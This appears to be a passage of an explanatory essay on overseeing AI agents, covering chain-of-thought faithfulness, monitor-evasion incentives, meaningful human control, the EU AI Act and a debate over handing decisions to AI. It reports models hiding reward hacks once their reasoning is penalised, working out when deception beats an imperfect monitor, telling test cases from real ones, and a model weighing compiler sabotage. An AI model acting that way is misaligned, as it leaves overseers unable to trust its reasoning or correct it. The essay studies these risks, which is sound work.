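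*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how many steps of a model's reasoning affect its answer. It reports that a planted cue changed the answer in 58 of 100 examples, and that with the cue present, far fewer steps affected the answer, although the reasoning remained readable. In the five examples where the model resisted the cue, the number of steps that affected the answer hardly changed, but five cases are too few to rely on.

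### Cues that arrive through the shop's own records

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the refund agent's situation than the science-quiz hints do, because it tests what happens when an influence reaches a model through a tool. Agents use tools to fetch emails, notes and records, much as the refund agent looks up orders. The test gives the model a task and a clue to somebody's preferences, for example that the person holds conservative views. The clue is either in the user's message or in something the tool returns, and it is either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

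They then asked whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than mentioning the clue. If *F* is how often answers follow the preference and *V* is how often the reasoning behind those answers records the decision, the rate of unrecorded influence is

*U* = *F* × (1 − *V*)

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of those cases, then *U*, the share of all answers that follow the preference without the reasoning recording it, is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

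For all 15 open models in the study, *V* was lower when the clue came through a tool, and also when the model had to infer the preference. The gap in *V* between clues in the user's message and clues from a tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling a model that someone would be monitoring its reasoning changed a related gap in *U* by no more than 0.07. Asking models to attribute information to its source improved some models' results, but partly by making them less open about clues in the user's message.

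A customer's file might contain an email in which a manager calls her a nuisance. If the refund agent behaves like the models in this study, the email could influence its decision without the reasoning showing that influence. To check for this, the shop would do better to delete the email and rerun the claim than to read the reasoning more carefully.

Models also misdescribe their reasons without planted clues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) refers to earlier work in which models answered yes both to "Is *X* greater than *Y*?" and to the same question with *X* and *Y* reversed, giving reasoning to match each time. It adds a new kind of case, in which the reasoning contains nothing false but omits whatever determined the action, so nobody could predict the action from it. Tools for examining a model's internal states did not improve explanations of the small model Qwen3-8B when it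 was reasoning in text. The swaps in Claude's J-space show that interventions inside a model can isolate a cause, but the researcher must know which concept to look for.

Training can make a model's written reasoning reveal more about what influenced its answer. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its written reasoning affects its answer. In the paper's examples, a model trained this way and one trained by an older method both abandon a correct answer for a hinted wrong one, but only the first mentions the hint. The first model is just as easily misled, but a monitor would have a better chance of noticing.

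### Penalising the reasoning

An obvious way to stop a model from planning something bad is to penalise it when it writes down the plan. Google has published evidence of what training on the reasoning can do in cases of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without accomplishing the task.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduce Google's approach to safety and security for the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses an existing training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it. The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, the reasoning used 61% fewer words associated with hacking, but features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more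 common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, the figures are worse than they look. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, there would be about 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks would have quadrupled from about 112 to 459, while openly acknowledged ones fell only from about 888 to 801. The training made the model less likely to mention its hacks but did not reduce hacking.

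*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another passage of the report, in which Google says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that the monitors stay useful. Google also urges other developers to keep their models' reasoning transparent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several organisations, had already called this kind of oversight promising but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

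Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns rewards for finishing tasks and loses them when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule increases the agent's average reward whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If misleading a customer earned the refund agent 10 extra points, and a monitor caught one lie in five and deducted 40 points each time, lying would gain 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 points on average. Training would then favour treating the rule as an obstacle.

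Baum argues that the same pressure can favour *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning biased towards a convenient conclusion, even if training never scores the reasoning itself. An agent that persuades itself that the customer has no right to a refund may lie more effectively, and more training could make it better at evading the monitor. Raising the penalty to 60 would make lying unprofitable in this example, but only until the agent learned to get caught less than one time in six. Baum's analysis of incentives is theoretical, so it shows what training can favour but not how far training has already had this effect on current models. The Gemini run provides only one small example.

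### Checking a tool and checking an agent

Overseeing a system that only selects is quality control. The bank can take a sample of past applicants, compare their estimated chances of default with what happened, and look for groups that the formula scores wrongly. If it checks 300 outputs at random and finds no errors, it has good reason to think that the error rate is under 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean results would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

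That calculation assumes that errors are as common during the check as at other times. A formula meets this assumption as long as the applicants are similar in both periods, because it computes the same score whether or not anyone is watching, but a system that acts on goals may not. If the refund agent is aiming to close claims and can tell test claims from real ones, 300 honest rulings on test claims are weak evidence of how it treats customers. An overseer therefore has to ask what the agent is aiming at, and test it in situations where that aim and the shop's would lead to different rulings. For example, the shop could write claims that the agent could close fastest by lying, make them look as much like ordinary claims as possible, and see what it does.

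Even good behaviour can be hard to interpret. thezvi quotes from Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning about sabotaging a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. The model decided against it on the grounds that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI". If that was its real reason, it would no longer apply once the model felt sure that nobody would find out. An inspector who recorded only the outcome would pass the model without noticing this.

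A system that pursues the wrong goal needs the same scrutiny whether or not it is conscious. But it does matter whether the system chooses, because looking for aims in a formula that has none is pointless, and overseers run a serious risk if they treat an agent that has aims as though it were a formula.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that requiring a person to approve each output is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Their paper grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons and adapts a theory of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control what they do if it comes from a process that is their own and is *reasons-responsive*, meaning that it lets them recognise reasons and would have led them to act differently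 if the reasons had been different.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stretch this idea across people and machines. They propose two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing*: for any outcome, there is at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who also understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

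Tracking doesn't require a machine to understand reasons as reasons. The loan-scoring model would satisfy the condition if its scores rose and fell with what should matter to a lender, and fail it if they followed the applicant's postcode because of who lives there. The refund agent would satisfy it if it paid for kettles that broke through a fault and stopped paying when the shop had a good reason to stop. If the agent has goals of its own, it may seem to track the shop's reasons only because doing so has also closed claims quickly so far. The theory therefore allows for a system that chooses, but the tracking condition is harder to verify for such a system.

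The tracing condition concerns only people, and it can fail even when someone signs every decision. For example, a loan officer might have to approve or reject 300 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 96 seconds for each. She might also have no training in how the model works, and the bank might count every disagreement with it as a delay. If the bank turned out to have refused people unfairly, the file would show her signature on the refusals but would not name the managers who chose the model and might have understood its faults.

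In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame for a complex system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

A partial example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its computer was driving. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But federal investigators had found that Uber did too little to keep its safety drivers attentive, and that it had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer drove. The driver had some control,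 since she might have braked in time if she had been watching the road, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly, which is to watch a machine that nearly always works.

The remedy for the loan officer is to give her fewer cases, proper training and the authority to disagree, or to stop describing her as the decision-maker. Removing her might even improve control, if the managers then had to answer for the model themselves.

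### The EU's oversight article

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is an attempt to write some of this into law. It covers *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would probably apply to the loan-scoring model. It probably would not apply to the refund agent, because deciding ordinary refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and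 authority. If the bank took that requirement seriously, it would give its officer more than 96 seconds.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

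The article requires the same abilities of the overseer whether the system is a formula or an agent, and it doesn't mention consciousness. Its weakness is the requirement that the overseer be able to interpret the output correctly. For a formula, that means knowing what a score of 9% stands for. For an agent, it would have to include knowing what the agent was trying to achieve, and an overseer who relied on the agent's written reasoning to find out could easily be wrong.

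### Human control above finishing the task

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct deals more directly with systems that pursue goals. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company published the draft in September 2026 for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

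Under this code, if a fraud check blocked a payment, a refund agent would have to leave the claim open, even if it could pay the customer through the shop's gift-card system. Such a rule makes no sense for a loan-scoring formula, which cannot look for a way round anything. So the code presupposes that its models act on goals flexibly enough to find a way round a rule, but not that they are conscious. A non-conscious agent that resisted shutdown so that it could keep closing claims would be as much of a problem as one that resisted out of fear.

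If a model were conscious and had experiences that mattered to it, shutting it down might harm it, and people would have to weigh that harm. They would still have reason to keep the ability to stop a system whose aims nobody can check, much as a government may quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, provided it treats the traveller decently.

### Handing decisions over

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much decision-making people should ever hand over to AI. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads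 Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports Amodei's response. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

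Amodei's distinction is useful, and the shop already relies on it. Letting the agent rule on a cracked kettle is different from letting it decide what the refund policy is for. But if the agent rules on thousands of claims that the instructions leave open, its rulings become the policy in practice, whether or not anyone at the shop would have approved it. A society could hand over much of its government in the same way, one task at a time, without anyone proposing it.

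Most of the reasons against giving an AI system the final say would apply even to a superintelligent system, whether or not it was conscious. Voters can remove a minister, a patient can ask a doctor to explain herself, and people can correct each other's mistakes only while they keep the power to do so. Arguments like Véliz's are an exception, because they hold that a being that feels nothing cannot act for moral reasons. Anyone who accepts such an argument has an extra reason not to give a non-conscious system the final say on moral questions, however good its record, though on Semler's view that reason fails.

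Evidence that an AI system was conscious would remove the extra reason for people to keep the final decision, but it wouldn't give the system a right to make that decision. It would be a reason to take the system's interests into account, as people do with animals and children, who don't get to make the final decision either.
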